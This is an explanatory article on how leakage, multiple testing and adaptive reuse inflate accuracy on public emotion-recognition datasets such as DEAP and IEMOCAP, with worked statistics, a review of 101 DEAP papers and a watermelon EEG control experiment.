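# Overfitting and multiple testing on reused public emotion datasets, and how to guard against them

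## What are public emotion datasets, and what counts as overusing one?

Affective computing, which the computer scientist Rosalind Picard proposed in the 1990s, is the branch of computer science concerned with systems that recognise, interpret or simulate human emotion. Most of the work is on recognition, in which a program estimates what a person feels or expresses. It may use a photograph of a face, a voice, text, heartbeat, skin sweat response, or an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers build these programs from examples that people have labelled with emotions, then use other labelled examples to measure how often the programs are right. A public emotion dataset is a collection of such examples that its makers share with other researchers. Much of the field's evidence comes from a handful of these datasets,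 most of them small.

### Labels

A label is either a category, such as anger, fear or surprise, or a position on a scale. In *EEG based Emotion Recognition* (2022), Li, Zhang and colleagues trace the categories to psychologists such as Paul Ekman, who held that emotion consists of a few basic states. The usual scales are valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how intense it is, from calm to excited). People often rate themselves on the Self-Assessment Manikin, a row of cartoon figures that typically stands for the numbers 1 to 9. Many studies then divide the scale in two and train a program only to tell high valence from low.

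Labels also depend on who assigns them. In *IEMOCAP*, Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008) recorded actors in conversation and had three students judge each turn of speech, with the majority vote as the label. When six of the actors later judged their own improvised turns, they matched the majority label 60% of the time on average, compared with 79% for the outside raters. Some of that gap exists because the outside raters' own votes determined the majority label, but Busso and colleagues still saw a mismatch between what people express and what others perceive.

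In SEED, an EEG dataset, each label comes from the film clip, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Stimuli and Experiment*. Everyone who watched a clip chosen as negative is therefore labeled negative, whatever they felt. An accuracy of 80% on SEED measures agreement with the choice of film, while the same score on a dataset labeled by bystanders measures agreement with their judgments.

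### The datasets

| Dataset | People | Samples | Signals | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 10 actors | 10,039 turns of speech; 5,531 in the common four-class version | Voice, video, motion capture | Categories and scales, from outside raters |
| DEAP | 32 | 1,280 trials (40 one-minute music videos each) | EEG and other bodily signals; face video for 22 people | Self-rated valence, arousal, dominance, liking |
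| SEED | 15 | 675 trials (15 film clips, three sessions each) | EEG; eye movements for 12 people | Positive, neutral or negative, set by the clip |
| WESAD | 15 | Continuous recordings from a lab study | Wrist and chest sensors | Neutral, stress or amusement, plus self-reports |
| CASME II | 26 | 247 clips (256 in some later papers) | High-speed face video | Five classes |
| CMU-MOSI | 89 | 2,199 clips from 93 online videos | Speech, face, transcript | Sentiment from −3 to +3, mean of five outside raters |
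| AffectNet | Not recorded | About 450,000 hand-labelled photographs | Faces from the web | Eight categories, plus valence and arousal, from outside raters |

The four-class version of IEMOCAP keeps the turns that raters called neutral, sad, angry, happy or excited, and merges the last two. Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues (2023), in *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems*, found that this version was the most common in the literature. It has about seven hours of speech from the same ten people. CMU-MOSI, introduced by Zadeh, Zellers and colleagues in *MOSI* (2016), records how positive or negative a speaker sounds about a subject, which is close to emotion but narrower. WESAD adds stress to the list of states, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *WESAD (Wearable Stress and Affect Detection)* (2018).

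CASME II contains clips of micro-expressions, facial movements lasting up to about half a second that people make while trying to hide a feeling. Yan, Li and colleagues (2014), in *CASME II*, labelled them using the muscles that moved, the participant's own report, and the content of the video the participant was watching. They reported 247 clips, the same number listed on the official *Database Access* page. Varanka, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis*, list 256, so two papers that report results on CASME II may not have used exactly the same clips.

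AffectNet is unusually large. Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) built it by sending 1,250 emotion-related queries in six languages to three search engines and paying twelve annotators to label faces from the results. About 319,000 of the 450,000 images received one of the eight emotion labels; the annotators marked the rest as showing no face, some other expression, or an expression they were unsure about. Two annotators independently labelled 36,000 of the images and agreed on 60.7% of them.

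For the other datasets, the number of samples can make them look larger than they are. DEAP's 1,280 trials come from 32 people. Researchers commonly cut EEG recordings into two-second windows, which would turn DEAP into 38,400 samples without adding any people or ratings.

### Why researchers keep returning to the same few

The most obvious reason researchers reuse public emotion datasets is that new ones take so much time, labor and money to make. IEMOCAP took about 20 months from design to finished files. For CASME II, Yan and colleagues recruited 35 people, examined nearly 3,000 facial movements frame by frame, and ended up with usable clips from 26 participants. Ahmad and Khan (2022), in *A Survey on Physiological Signal Based Emotion Recognition*, list eight public datasets of bodily signals, the largest with 86 participants, and attribute the small numbers to the elaborate collection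 process. AffectNet's budget allowed only one annotator for most images.

Privacy and copyright further limit the supply of datasets, because faces and voices identify people and someone owns the film or television material. Busso and colleagues cited both problems as reasons emotion collections made from broadcasts could not circulate widely. Anyone who wants CASME II must sign a licence agreement. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Dataset Summary* for DEAP, copyright prevents the university from distributing the music videos that participants watched, so another laboratory cannot easily repeat the experiment with the same material.

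Researchers also reuse datasets so that they can compare methods. A new method's score means little without older scores on the same data, so the datasets with the most past results attract the most new ones. *LibEMER* (2025), a software library for comparing methods that combine EEG with other signals, uses SEED, the related SEED-V, and DEAP, partly because they are often used. For micro-expressions, *A Survey of Automatic Facial Micro-Expression Analysis* called CASME II the largest and most widely used database at the time. Larger ones now exist, such as CASME II's successor, CAS(ME)³, for which Varanka and colleagues list 860 clips from 94 people in one subset.

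*The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (Khan, Sweet and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough count of papers using DEAP. Its search covered 2017 to 2023 and left 385 papers after filtering, 11 of them from 2017 and 146 from 2023. The search terms included general phrases such as "EEG emotion classification" as well as the dataset's name, so the figure shows the scale and growth of use, not an exact total. dkNET's *DEAPdataset* entry, in a registry of research resources, listed the original site as out of service in December 2025.

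This reuse does a lot of good. Queen Mary University of London released DEAP so that others could test their own methods on it. When two programs are tested on the same recordings with the same labels and the same split, a difference in score cannot be due to one team having easier recordings. Shared data also lets outsiders check published work, which they could not do with private recordings. Antoniou and colleagues tried to reproduce nine speech systems with public code on IEMOCAP and counted five as reproducible. The code for three others would not run, and the last matched its published score only under its own unusual choice of emotion classes.

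### How researchers test a model

A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training data that will not recur in new data. With enough adjustable parameters, it can score well on the examples it learned from simply by memorising them. For example, a speech model has overfitted if it has learned how one actor sounds instead of how anger sounds.

The standard defence is to divide the data into three sets. Researchers fit the model on the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions of it, such as a larger and a smaller network, and use the test set for a final estimate of how well the chosen version works on new data. For AffectNet, Mollahosseini and colleagues reserved the images with two annotators as the test set, drew 500 images per category at random for validation, and trained on the remainder.

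Small datasets cannot spare that much data, so researchers use cross-validation. They split the data into parts, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every part. IEMOCAP has no official test set, and Antoniou and colleagues describe two usual ways of dividing it, which are to leave out one recording session (two speakers) at a time or one speaker at a time. They recommend ten rounds, each with eight speakers for training, one for validation and one for testing.

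Both of these are person-independent splits: nobody appears in both the training and the test data. If the same actor appeared in both, the model could score well by recognising the actor's voice and relying on how that actor usually behaved. Person-independent splits matter for EEG too, because the signal differs greatly from person to person, as Kukhilava, Tsmindashvili and colleagues stress in *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2025). A person-dependent test suits a headset that its owner will calibrate before use, but it doesn't estimate how well the headset would work on a stranger.

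Studies that look for effects, such as a link between heart rate and rated arousal, usually report a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no effect. Suppose a program predicts whether one DEAP participant rated each of the 40 videos high or low on valence, and gets 26 right. Somebody tossing a coin would get 26 or more right about 4% of the time, so p = 0.04. People often misread this as a 4% probability that the program is guessing. By convention, researchers treat p below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. A false positive is a test result that indicates an effect where there is none. If this program had learned nothing about emotion and was merely lucky, its 26 out of 40 would be a false positive.

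### Leakage, multiple testing and adaptive reuse

Writers on the subject often run together three problems that have different causes and different remedies.

Leakage happens within a single study, when information about the test data reaches the model before the researchers score it. Khan and colleagues describe a common route in EEG work, where a team cuts each trial into short segments and then shuffles them, so segments from the same trial end up in both the training and test data. Another route is tuning on the test set, which Varanka and colleagues found in a program from a 2019 micro-expression competition. During training, the code checked the model against the test data after each pass and kept the version with the best score. This would be impossible in real use, where the correct answers aren't known in advance. The error was discovered because the competition required entrants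 to publish their code. A team can leak test data this way even on a dataset nobody else has used, and it can fix the problem on its own.

Multiple testing can also happen within one study, even without leakage. If a team correlates the strength of four frequency bands at each of DEAP's 32 EEG electrodes with each of the four ratings that participants gave after every video, it runs 512 tests. Even if every test is done correctly and no band at any electrode is related to emotion, about 26 tests would come out positive at the 0.05 threshold. Reporting only those tests, without saying how many were run, would make chance results look like real findings. Trying twenty models and publishing only the best score creates the same problem, even when the paper contains no p-value.

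Adaptive reuse means choosing the next analysis in light of earlier results on the same data. It can happen across studies or within one team's series of experiments. Suppose one group reports that a certain way of representing speech does well on IEMOCAP. A second group starts from that representation, adds a component, and keeps it because the score rises. A third group builds on the second group's design. Even if every group used person-independent splits, kept its own test folds out of training and corrected for its own tests, the third group's design still depends on how earlier designs scored on the recordings it will use for testing. Part of its score may be adaptive overfitting, the part that would disappear on fresh data from the same source.

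Cross-validation makes overuse harder to avoid. Each of IEMOCAP's ten speakers takes a turn as the test speaker, so a published average contains information about all ten, and no unused speaker remains for a final test. With AffectNet's fixed division, a group can at least make its choices using the validation images and use the test set only once.

The number of papers that use a dataset measures its exposure, but cannot by itself show that researchers have overused it. The harm depends on what they did with what they learned from the data. If 385 teams each settled on a method before seeing anyone's results on DEAP, none of them would be reusing the data adaptively, although a reader who picked out the highest of the 385 scores would still face a multiple testing problem. Ten teams that each adjusted their design to the previous team's score would be reusing the data adaptively from the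 second team on. A publication count also misses every version that a team tried and dropped.

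## How does repeated analysis create effects that are not there?

Any dataset contains some patterns that arose by chance and would not appear if someone collected the data again. Researchers who run a single analysis chosen in advance will seldom find these patterns, but those who run many analyses will. The problem gets worse when they keep the best of many models, and worse still when they use old scores to build new models.

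DEAP, a dataset from Koelstra, Mühl and colleagues, has 40 trials from each of 32 people, or 1,280 in all. As a simplified example, suppose that 640 trials are labelled "high valence" and 640 "low valence" (the real ratings don't divide so neatly), and that the programs being tested have no ability to predict valence, so their accuracy over an unlimited number of new trials would be 50%. Any score reliably above 50% then comes from the analysis. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions, not from running programs on DEAP.

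### Many tests

A program that guesses at random will get about 640 of the 1,280 trials right. About one in twenty such programs will get 670 or more right (52.3%), and a researcher who uses the conventional 0.05 threshold will treat that score as evidence that the program works.

Now suppose a team tests twenty guessers. Each has a 95% chance of failing, as it should. If the tests are independent, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false positive. For m independent tests the formula is

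1 − (1 − 0.05)^m

This gives 23% for five tests, 64% for twenty and 99% for a hundred.

Tests on a single dataset are rarely independent. Neighbouring EEG electrodes pick up much the same signal, so a test at one will often agree with a test at the next. If twenty tests were copies of one another, the chance of any false positive would still be 5%. Overlap therefore lowers the chance of getting any false positives, but their average number stays at 0.05 × m. False positives from overlapping tests tend to occur together, so six adjacent electrodes that all show an effect may reflect a single chance fluctuation rather than six separate pieces of evidence.

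Readers can allow for this if they know how many tests a team ran. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues note in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that correction methods exist for when researchers choose all their analyses before collecting data.

### The best of many models

Measured accuracy also depends on luck. Its standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dive into Deep Learning* that this error is at most √(0.25/n) for n independent trials. A classifier that guesses with 50% accuracy has this maximum standard error, which is 1.4 percentage points for 1,280 trials. Reducing it to one point would take 2,500 trials.

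If a hundred models guess independently on the test, their scores form a bell curve around 50%, with about two-thirds of them within 1.4 points (one standard error) of it. The highest of a hundred independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the middle, so the expected best score is 50 + 2.5 × 1.4, or 53.5%. A team that publishes only the best model's score would report above-chance accuracy for a model that was only guessing.

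The effect grows slowly. The best of a thousand guessers would reach about 54.5%, and the best of a million only 56.8%. Picking a winner therefore cannot by itself explain an accuracy of 90% on 1,280 independent trials; that takes either real signal or leakage. It can easily explain an improvement of two or three points over the previous best. (The calculation assumes that the models make unrelated mistakes. Models with similar designs tend to fail on the same trials, so their scores spread out less and the best one gains less.)

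### Why 1,280 trials may be worth only 261

So far, each trial has counted as a separate coin toss. But trials from the same person have a lot in common, so chance affects the results more.

Suppose half the participants rated 27 of their 40 videos high and 13 low, and the other half did the reverse, so the totals still balance at 640 each. Now suppose a program can tell people apart but has learned nothing about emotion. It picks "high" or "low" at random for each person and gives that answer for all 40 videos. It will get either 27 or 13 right for each person, so its score depends on 32 random picks instead of 1,280.

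Statisticians describe the loss with the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones in hand. When every person contributes 40 trials, it is

n / (1 + (40 − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between being right on one trial and being right on another from the same person. The 39 appears because each trial shares some of its luck with the 39 others.

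A person's 40 trials form 780 pairs. The program is right on both trials or wrong on both in 429 pairs, and right on only one in the other 351. The difference is 78, so r in this example is 78 / 780 = 0.1. The divisor is then 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, and 1,280 / 4.9 is about 261.

With 261 independent trials, the standard error is √(0.25/261), or 3.1 points. The best of a hundred such programs again scores about 2.5 standard errors above 50%, which is now 57.8% instead of 53.5%. A single program also has about a 19% chance of reaching the 670 correct answers needed to pass the test, while the researcher believes the chance is 5%.

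The value r = 0.1 is only an illustration. The effective sample size would be 434 at r = 0.05 and 101 at r = 0.3. A person-independent split doesn't remove the problem, because the trials of each test person still resemble one another.

Cutting the recordings into short windows makes the mistake much worse. If DEAP's 38,400 two-second windows were independent, the standard error would be 0.26 percentage points. A researcher who assumed they were independent would calculate that the lucky 57.8% was thirty standard errors above chance.

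### Building the next model from old scores

A team that picks the best of a hundred models throws away 99 scores. It can get much further by using all of them. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how far with what they call the boosting attack, after boosting, a standard technique for combining many weak predictors into a strong one. They had in mind a competition in which the organiser keeps the test labels secret and tells entrants only their scores. On the DEAP example, a slightly stronger version goes like this:

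1. Submit a hundred lists of random answers for the 1,280 trials, and note each list's score.
2. Reverse every answer in any list that scored below half, so that a list with 49% becomes one with 51%.
3. For each trial, take a majority vote of the hundred lists, and submit the result.

The final list should score about 59%, or about 67% with 400 random lists instead of 100. The method uses no brain signals, and it would still be right half the time on new trials.

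The 59% comes partly from reversing the lists that scored below 50%. A random list's score differs from 50%, in either direction, by an average of 0.8 standard errors, or 1.1 points. After the reversals, no list scores below 50%, so the average list is right on 51.1% of the trials.

On average, about 51.1 of the hundred votes on a trial are correct, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is right when more than 50 votes are correct. The average is 1.1 votes above 50, a lead of 0.22 standard deviations, so the majority is right about 59% of the time. With 400 lists, the average is about 204.5 correct votes, half the votes is 200, and the standard deviation is 10. The lead is now 0.45 standard deviations, so the majority is right about 67% of the time. Quadrupling the number of lists quadruples the lead in votes but only doubles the standard deviation, so the lead measured in standard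 deviations grows with the square root of the number of lists.

In general it is √(2k/(πn)) for k lists and n trials. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) derives the same expression from a similar example, in which an analyst reverses the sign of meaningless measurements and adds them up. Blum and Hardt's version discards the lists that score below half instead of reversing them, which leaves about half as many votes and gives roughly 56% and 62%.

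| Models or tests tried | Chance of at least one false positive | Best score, independent trials | Best score, effective sample size 261 | Majority vote after reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 52.6% | 55.8% | 54% |
| 100 | 99% | 53.5% | 57.8% | 59% |
| 400 | Nearly 100% | 54.1% | 59.2% | 67% |

Blum and Hardt tried their attack on 12,000 random labels. They used 4,000 to compute the scores shown to the attacker and set aside the other 8,000. As submissions accumulated, the score on the 4,000 climbed well above chance, while accuracy on the 8,000 stayed near 50%. Rounding the scores does little to stop the attack, which works as long as they are accurate to within 1/√n. That is 2.8 points for 1,280 trials, so the attack would work on DEAP even if papers reported only whole percentages. Smith and Ullman (2025), in *Adaptive Data Analysis*, teach a variant that gives more weight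 to lists whose scores are further from 50%. In their example, with 1,000 labels and 100 submissions, it overstates accuracy by about ten points, which matches the formula above.

The attack is unnecessary on DEAP itself, since the labels are public and a cheat could copy them. It matters because it shows how much people can learn about a test set from scores alone, even if they never look at the labels. It also requires very little adaptation, because all hundred random lists can be prepared before the first score comes back and only the final vote depends on the results. Someone who reads a hundred published accuracies and then combines the methods that did well is following a procedure with the same structure, although the published methods should be better than random.

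Ordinary feature selection can also create false effects, even when the analyst checks each feature against held-out data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an experiment with many random measurements and labels unrelated to them. The analyst keeps a measurement only if its correlation with the label has the same sign in the training data and the held-out data, and is at least one standard error from zero in both.

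Suppose the 1,280 trials are split into a training half and a test half of 640 each, and the analysis starts with 1,000 meaningless measurements. Each has about a 5% chance of passing the double check, so around 50 survive. A classifier that adds up the survivors, each with the sign of its correlation, would be right on about two-thirds of the trials in each half. Researchers usually look for overfitting by checking whether the training score is far above the test score, so they would miss it here.

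Statisticians knew about a version of this problem long before machine-learning competitions. In a simulation by David Freedman, described in an overview by Dwork and colleagues, an analyst fits an equation to unrelated variables, drops those that aren't significant, and refits the equation with the remaining variables. Some relationships then appear significant even though none exist, because the significance tests on the second fit aren't adjusted for the first.

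### How large the error can get

The difference between choosing models in advance and choosing them by earlier scores can be made exact. Suppose first that a team fixes k models before it scores any of them. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of n independent results strays far from its true value. Adding up the risk for all k models, Blum and Hardt give the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε as no more than

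2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With 100 models and 1,280 independent trials, there is a 95% probability that every score is within 5.7 points of its true value. With 10,000 models, the margin is only 7.1 points. The margin grows roughly in proportion to √(log k / n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of trials. Because k enters only through its logarithm, it is safe to test a great many models, provided that the results don't influence which ones are tested.

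Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, explain what changes when the team lets earlier scores influence its next model. A model can get anywhere from 0 to 1,280 trials right, so the first score has 1,281 possible values, and each may lead the team to a different second model. The possible choices form a tree, with up to 1,281 second models, about 1.6 million third models, and at most 1,281^k models in total after k rounds. Because the tree includes what the team would do under every possible outcome, it doesn't depend on the data, so the inequality for models fixed in advance applies to every model in it.

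But the number of models is now 1,281^k instead of k, and its logarithm is k × log 1,281. Because k is now outside the logarithm, the limit on the error grows roughly with √k. That limit is 17 points for ten models and 53 points for a hundred, which is too wide to be useful.

The boosting attack produces errors of order √(k/n) on an ordinary test set, so the bound is not just a weakness of the proof, even though the team follows only one branch of the tree. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, call the difference from models fixed in advance an exponential loss in k. Going by these orders alone, the error from a hundred models doubles at a hundred million models if the team fixes them in advance, and at four hundred if it doesn't.

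Both results assume that the trials are independent. If only the 32 people are independent, the sample size in the inequality is 32 instead of 1,280, and the margin for a hundred models fixed in advance rises from 5.7 points to 36.

"Worst case" here means the largest error that any method of choosing models could produce, including methods no sensible researcher would use. In the analysis by Feldman and colleagues, the analyst starts with no knowledge of the correct labels and uses every score to infer them. Real researchers want a model that works, and they start with one that is better than guessing. Feldman and colleagues suggest that n should then be the number of trials that are still hard to classify. If a model reliably classifies 900 of the 1,280 trials correctly and guesses on the other 380, its accuracy is about 85%, and trying a hundred random lists of labels for the hard trials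 could raise that to about 90%. This false gain is roughly half of what a model that guessed on every trial would get, but it would be enough to look like a new record.

Two-class problems, such as high against low valence, are the most vulnerable to overfitting through repeated submissions. Feldman and colleagues proved that the number of submissions needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Part of the reason is that an attacker who learns that an answer is probably wrong can infer which is probably right when there are only two classes, but still has seven candidates with AffectNet's eight categories. Finding out how close ordinary research comes to this worst case requires evidence from test sets that many teams have used.

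### Analyses that nobody ran

These calculations count only the analyses that somebody carried out. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that this count is too low, even for a researcher who runs one test and reports it honestly, if the researcher would have run a different test had the data looked different.

For example, a researcher might suspect that heart rate is related to rated arousal. In a plot of the data, the two appear related among the women but hardly related among the men, so the researcher tests only the women, and has a good theoretical reason for doing so. If the pattern had been reversed, there would have been a good reason to test the men instead. The researcher runs only one test, at a threshold of 0.05. But if there is no relationship in either group and the groups are the same size, this procedure produces a false positive whenever either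 group would have passed the test, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%.

A study of DEAP involves many such choices. For example, researchers can divide the rating scale at its midpoint or at each person's median, keep or drop a participant with a noisy recording, and use the whole minute of video or only the last half. *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem* (Rubin, 2017) describes a researcher who transforms a variable because it happens to be skewed in this sample, but would not have done so in another. Five choices with two options each make 32 possible analyses. If these were independent and each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 81%. They overlap heavily, so the true figure is lower, but it will be well above 5% if the researcher tends to choose the option that makes the pattern clearer.

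One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study that linked men's upper-body strength to their views on redistributing wealth. In the American sample, the effect the researchers were looking for was not significant on the scale used in Denmark. They noticed that two of the questions correlated poorly with the rest and removed them, and the effect became significant. They disclosed this in the paper's supplement, and removing unreliable questions is reasonable. But Gelman and Loken object that the decision depended on the data, so the p-value no longer had its usual meaning.

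Gelman and Loken argue that this criticism can apply even when researchers truthfully say they ran only one test, because it counts as a single test only if they would have run the same one whatever the data looked like. Researchers often take the criticism as an accusation of fishing, which is running many tests and reporting the best one. Having the hypothesis in advance isn't enough either, because many different statistical tests could support a single scientific hypothesis, such as "arousal is related to heart rate."

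Gelman and Loken point out that a p-value depends on data nobody has, from imagined repetitions of the study. Calculating it requires knowing what the researchers would have done in each repetition. Gelman and Loken admit that it seems a little unfair to judge a study this way. In 2016 the American Statistical Association stated that valid conclusions from p-values require knowing at least how many analyses researchers conducted, and which. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but thought that even this was not enough, because it leaves out the analyses they would have done with different data.

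The problem is worst when effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy. Gelman and Loken don't expect it to matter much when real differences are large and researchers measure them precisely. Emotion datasets are usually closer to the first case, with a few dozen participants and labels that people often disagree on.

The paths are the same as the branches of Hardt and Recht's tree, since both represent what a researcher would have done under every outcome. On a public dataset, other people may have already made the first few choices. A newcomer to DEAP might decide to look only at certain electrodes because earlier papers found effects there, then write down the whole analysis before opening the files. The plan still depends on the data, because those earlier papers used the same 32 people. If their recordings had come out differently, the newcomer would have chosen different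 electrodes.

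## How often have emotion-recognition studies let test data shape the model?

Adaptive reuse can produce false gains even when every team keeps its test data separate from training. In much of the published work on DEAP, teams probably didn't keep the two separate. Khan and colleagues examined 101 papers that used the dataset and judged that 88 (87%) contained at least one of four mistakes that let test data shape the model.

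### A review of 101 DEAP papers

Khan and colleagues searched the Scopus database for English-language journal articles on recognising emotion from EEG with DEAP. From the 385 that passed their filters, they picked the most cited papers of each year from 2017 to 2023, if they could get the full text. They then dropped 13 that combined EEG with other signals. Two authors assessed each remaining paper independently, and the whole group discussed any disagreements.

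| Fault | What the team appears to have done | Papers judged faulty | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Cut trials into segments, then split the segments between training and test data | 58 | 4 |
| Settings | Chose the model's settings using data that included the test set | 33 | 13 |
| Choice by test score | Compared several models or sets of features on the test set and kept the best | 31 | Not given |
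| Feature reduction | Used the whole dataset to cut down the list of measurements, before splitting it | 27 | 8 |

They counted 42 papers with one fault, 33 with two, 11 with three and 2 with all four. The figure for feature reduction looks low only because 64 of the 101 papers didn't reduce their features. Of the 37 that did, just two clearly limited the step to the training data.

In papers that published test scores for several versions of their method, the gap between the best and worst version ranged from 0.24 to 49.7 percentage points. Some versions really are worse than others, so the gap probably overstates what a team gained by using test scores to choose a version.

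All of these counts depend on how the papers describe their work. Only eight papers linked to code or trained models, and most of those links lacked enough material to rerun the experiments. Khan and colleagues counted a paper as faulty if it described cutting trials into segments and then applying ten-fold cross-validation to them, although its authors may have kept each trial's segments together without mentioning it. The reviewers could also have missed faults, because they passed any paper whose text gave no sign of a problem. They acknowledge making many judgement calls. Readers also can't assume that papers followed standard practice where details are missing, since Kukhilava and colleagues found no shared evaluation protocol across 216 EEG emotion papers.

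The sample also leans towards highly cited papers. Leakage inflates accuracy, so if high accuracies attract citations, papers with leakage will be over-represented. The 87% is therefore a careful estimate for highly cited DEAP papers, and the rate among other DEAP papers could differ.

### Segments of one trial in both training and test data

Khan and colleagues deliberately introduced the most common fault to measure its effect. They analysed each DEAP participant separately, with 40 one-minute trials per person. They cut each trial into 60 one-second segments, which gave 2,400 examples per person, and every segment took its trial's label of high or low valence. They described each segment by the strength of its signal in five frequency bands. Their classifier, k-nearest neighbours, finds the five training segments most similar to a new one and assigns the label most of them have.

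They then tested this classifier in two ways. The faulty way was five-fold cross-validation on the pool of segments, so segments of one trial could end up in both the training and test sets. The sound way was to leave out one whole trial at a time. The classifier scored about 53% in the faulty test with uncut trials, over 90% with six segments per trial, and nearly 100% with 60. It stayed at around 52% in the sound test however finely they cut the trials.

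The random split explains most of this. A one-second test segment comes from a trial with 59 other segments, and a random five-fold split puts about 47 of them in the training data. EEG changes slowly, so those 47 are likely to be the test segment's closest matches, and they all have its label. The classifier only has to match a segment to its trial, which requires no information about emotion. Even with six segments per trial, about four of the other five end up in the training data, enough to form a majority among the test segment's five nearest neighbours.

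*CoupleFlow* (2026) reports a similar effect in a related task, identifying from EEG which of two voices a listener is attending to. Testing on windows from trials that also supplied training data raised accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 points. The paper attributes this increase to properties of a recording that stay much the same throughout a trial, such as electrode contact, posture and gaze. One of its datasets shows no link in time between the EEG and the sound, so any success there must come from how the data were split. When training and test trials were kept separate but shared the same stories, accuracy rose by no more than two points.

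The size of the effect also depends on the classifier. In EEG studies of mental workload with 74 participants, *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* compared splits that kept blocks of the recording session intact with splits that broke them up. The choice changed accuracy by up to 12.7 points for one type of classifier and up to 30.4 points for another.

Moreno-Alcayde, Traver and Leiva (2023), in *Sneaky emotions*, gradually varied the amount of shared data. They divided DEAP's participants into five groups and tested on one group at a time. Each group's recordings make up about 20% of the dataset. They set aside a small part of the test group's recordings for testing and moved between 0% and 80% of the rest into the training data, a proportion they call the data transfer rate. The test segments stayed the same, so a harder or easier test could not explain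 a change in score.

When none of the pool was used for training, the network was right about half the time, no better than guessing. At a transfer rate of 80%, its accuracy was 75% when the fixed test part was 16% of the dataset, and 86% when it was 4%, which left a larger pool to draw on. Across all experiments, the network's accuracy ranged from about 50% to nearly 90%. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier showed the same trend.

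Training on some data from the test person can be legitimate, and Moreno-Alcayde and colleagues suggest that a short calibration before use might help. But another of their experiments makes it doubtful that calibration explains most of the gain. They held out videos instead of people, so the training data included the same participants watching other videos, and accuracy again started at about 50%. Training on other recordings of the same person helped little, which suggests that the large gains came from having parts of the same recording in both the training and test data.

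Overlapping segments make the leakage worse. If four-second segments overlap by half, neighbouring segments share two seconds of signal, and a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Moreno-Alcayde and colleagues found that overlap alone clearly raised accuracy, and they call it one of the strongest forms of leakage.

Researchers had warned about the problem before many of the reviewed papers were published. *LGGNet* (2021), which introduced a neural network for EEG and tested it on DEAP, explained that shuffling segments before splitting the data produces very high scores, so it kept each trial's segments together.

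### Features and settings chosen with the test data

Khan and colleagues ran two more experiments on whole trials. For each DEAP participant, they trained on 28 trials (70%) and tested on the other 12. They measured the strength of four frequency bands at each electrode, which gave 128 numbers per trial, and kept the numbers that differed most between high and low valence.

Accuracy was 77.4% when they ranked the measurements using all 40 trials and 62.2% when they used only the training trials. With 128 measurements and 40 trials, some measurements will separate high from low by luck. If the ranking includes the test trials, the measurements that rank highly by luck will be ones that happen to work on those trials too. The model never trains on the test trials, which may be why so many teams consider the step harmless preparation.

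The other experiment concerned the program's settings, such as how many neighbours it uses and how it measures similarity. Khan and colleagues tried different combinations and kept the one with the highest test accuracy, 84.4%. When they instead chose the combination by cross-validation within the training data, test accuracy was 62.5%.

A gain of 22 points from adjusting a few settings is plausible because the test set is so small. With 12 trials, the standard error of a guesser's accuracy is 14 points, and the best of twenty independent guessers would be expected to score about 76%. Different settings of one classifier make many of the same mistakes, so it would take more than twenty of them to reach that score, but a computer can try many settings in almost no time.

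Even the accuracies obtained without leakage overstate how well the classifier works. Many participants rated more videos on one side of the scale than the other, so a program can score above 50% by favouring the more common answer. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, removes this advantage. By that measure, the properly chosen settings scored 58.9% for valence, 53.8% for arousal and 53.0% for dominance (how much in control the person feels). Without leakage, then, this classifier did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, though a better one might find more in the data.

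### The watermelon control

We can't tell from DEAP alone how much of a high score is false, because nobody knows how accurately a classifier can infer what a person felt from EEG. Someone could argue that the classifier scored nearly 100% on shuffled segments because shuffling gave it a fuller sample of each person's emotional responses.

Khan and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments on a watermelon. They fitted it with a 64-channel EEG cap, recorded for over an hour, and extracted 40 one-minute trials with 30-second gaps between them, to match the structure of DEAP. They labelled the trials 0 or 1 at random. Any signal came from the equipment, the surroundings and the fruit, and was unrelated to the labels, so the true accuracy of every possible method on new trials is 50%.

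Splitting the segments at random pushed the score far above chance, much as it had with DEAP. Selecting features on all the data gave 64%, against 47% when selection used only the training trials. Choosing settings on the test trials gave 77.7%, against 50.5% with the proper procedure. These high scores can't reflect real emotional responses, because a watermelon has none. The same procedure would also give high scores on human data that contained no emotions, so a high score from it isn't evidence of emotion recognition.

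The control doesn't measure how much any particular paper's accuracy was inflated. Some of the 88 papers may have had real signal as well as leakage, and the amount of inflation depends on the classifier, the number of segments and the number of versions tried.

Leakage is a separate problem from overuse. The watermelon recordings were new, so no earlier results on them could have influenced the analysis, yet the scores were still inflated. The DEAP papers have the same kind of fault, which arose within single studies, so the 87% is not evidence that collective reuse has made DEAP a less reliable benchmark.

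### Stopping at the best test score

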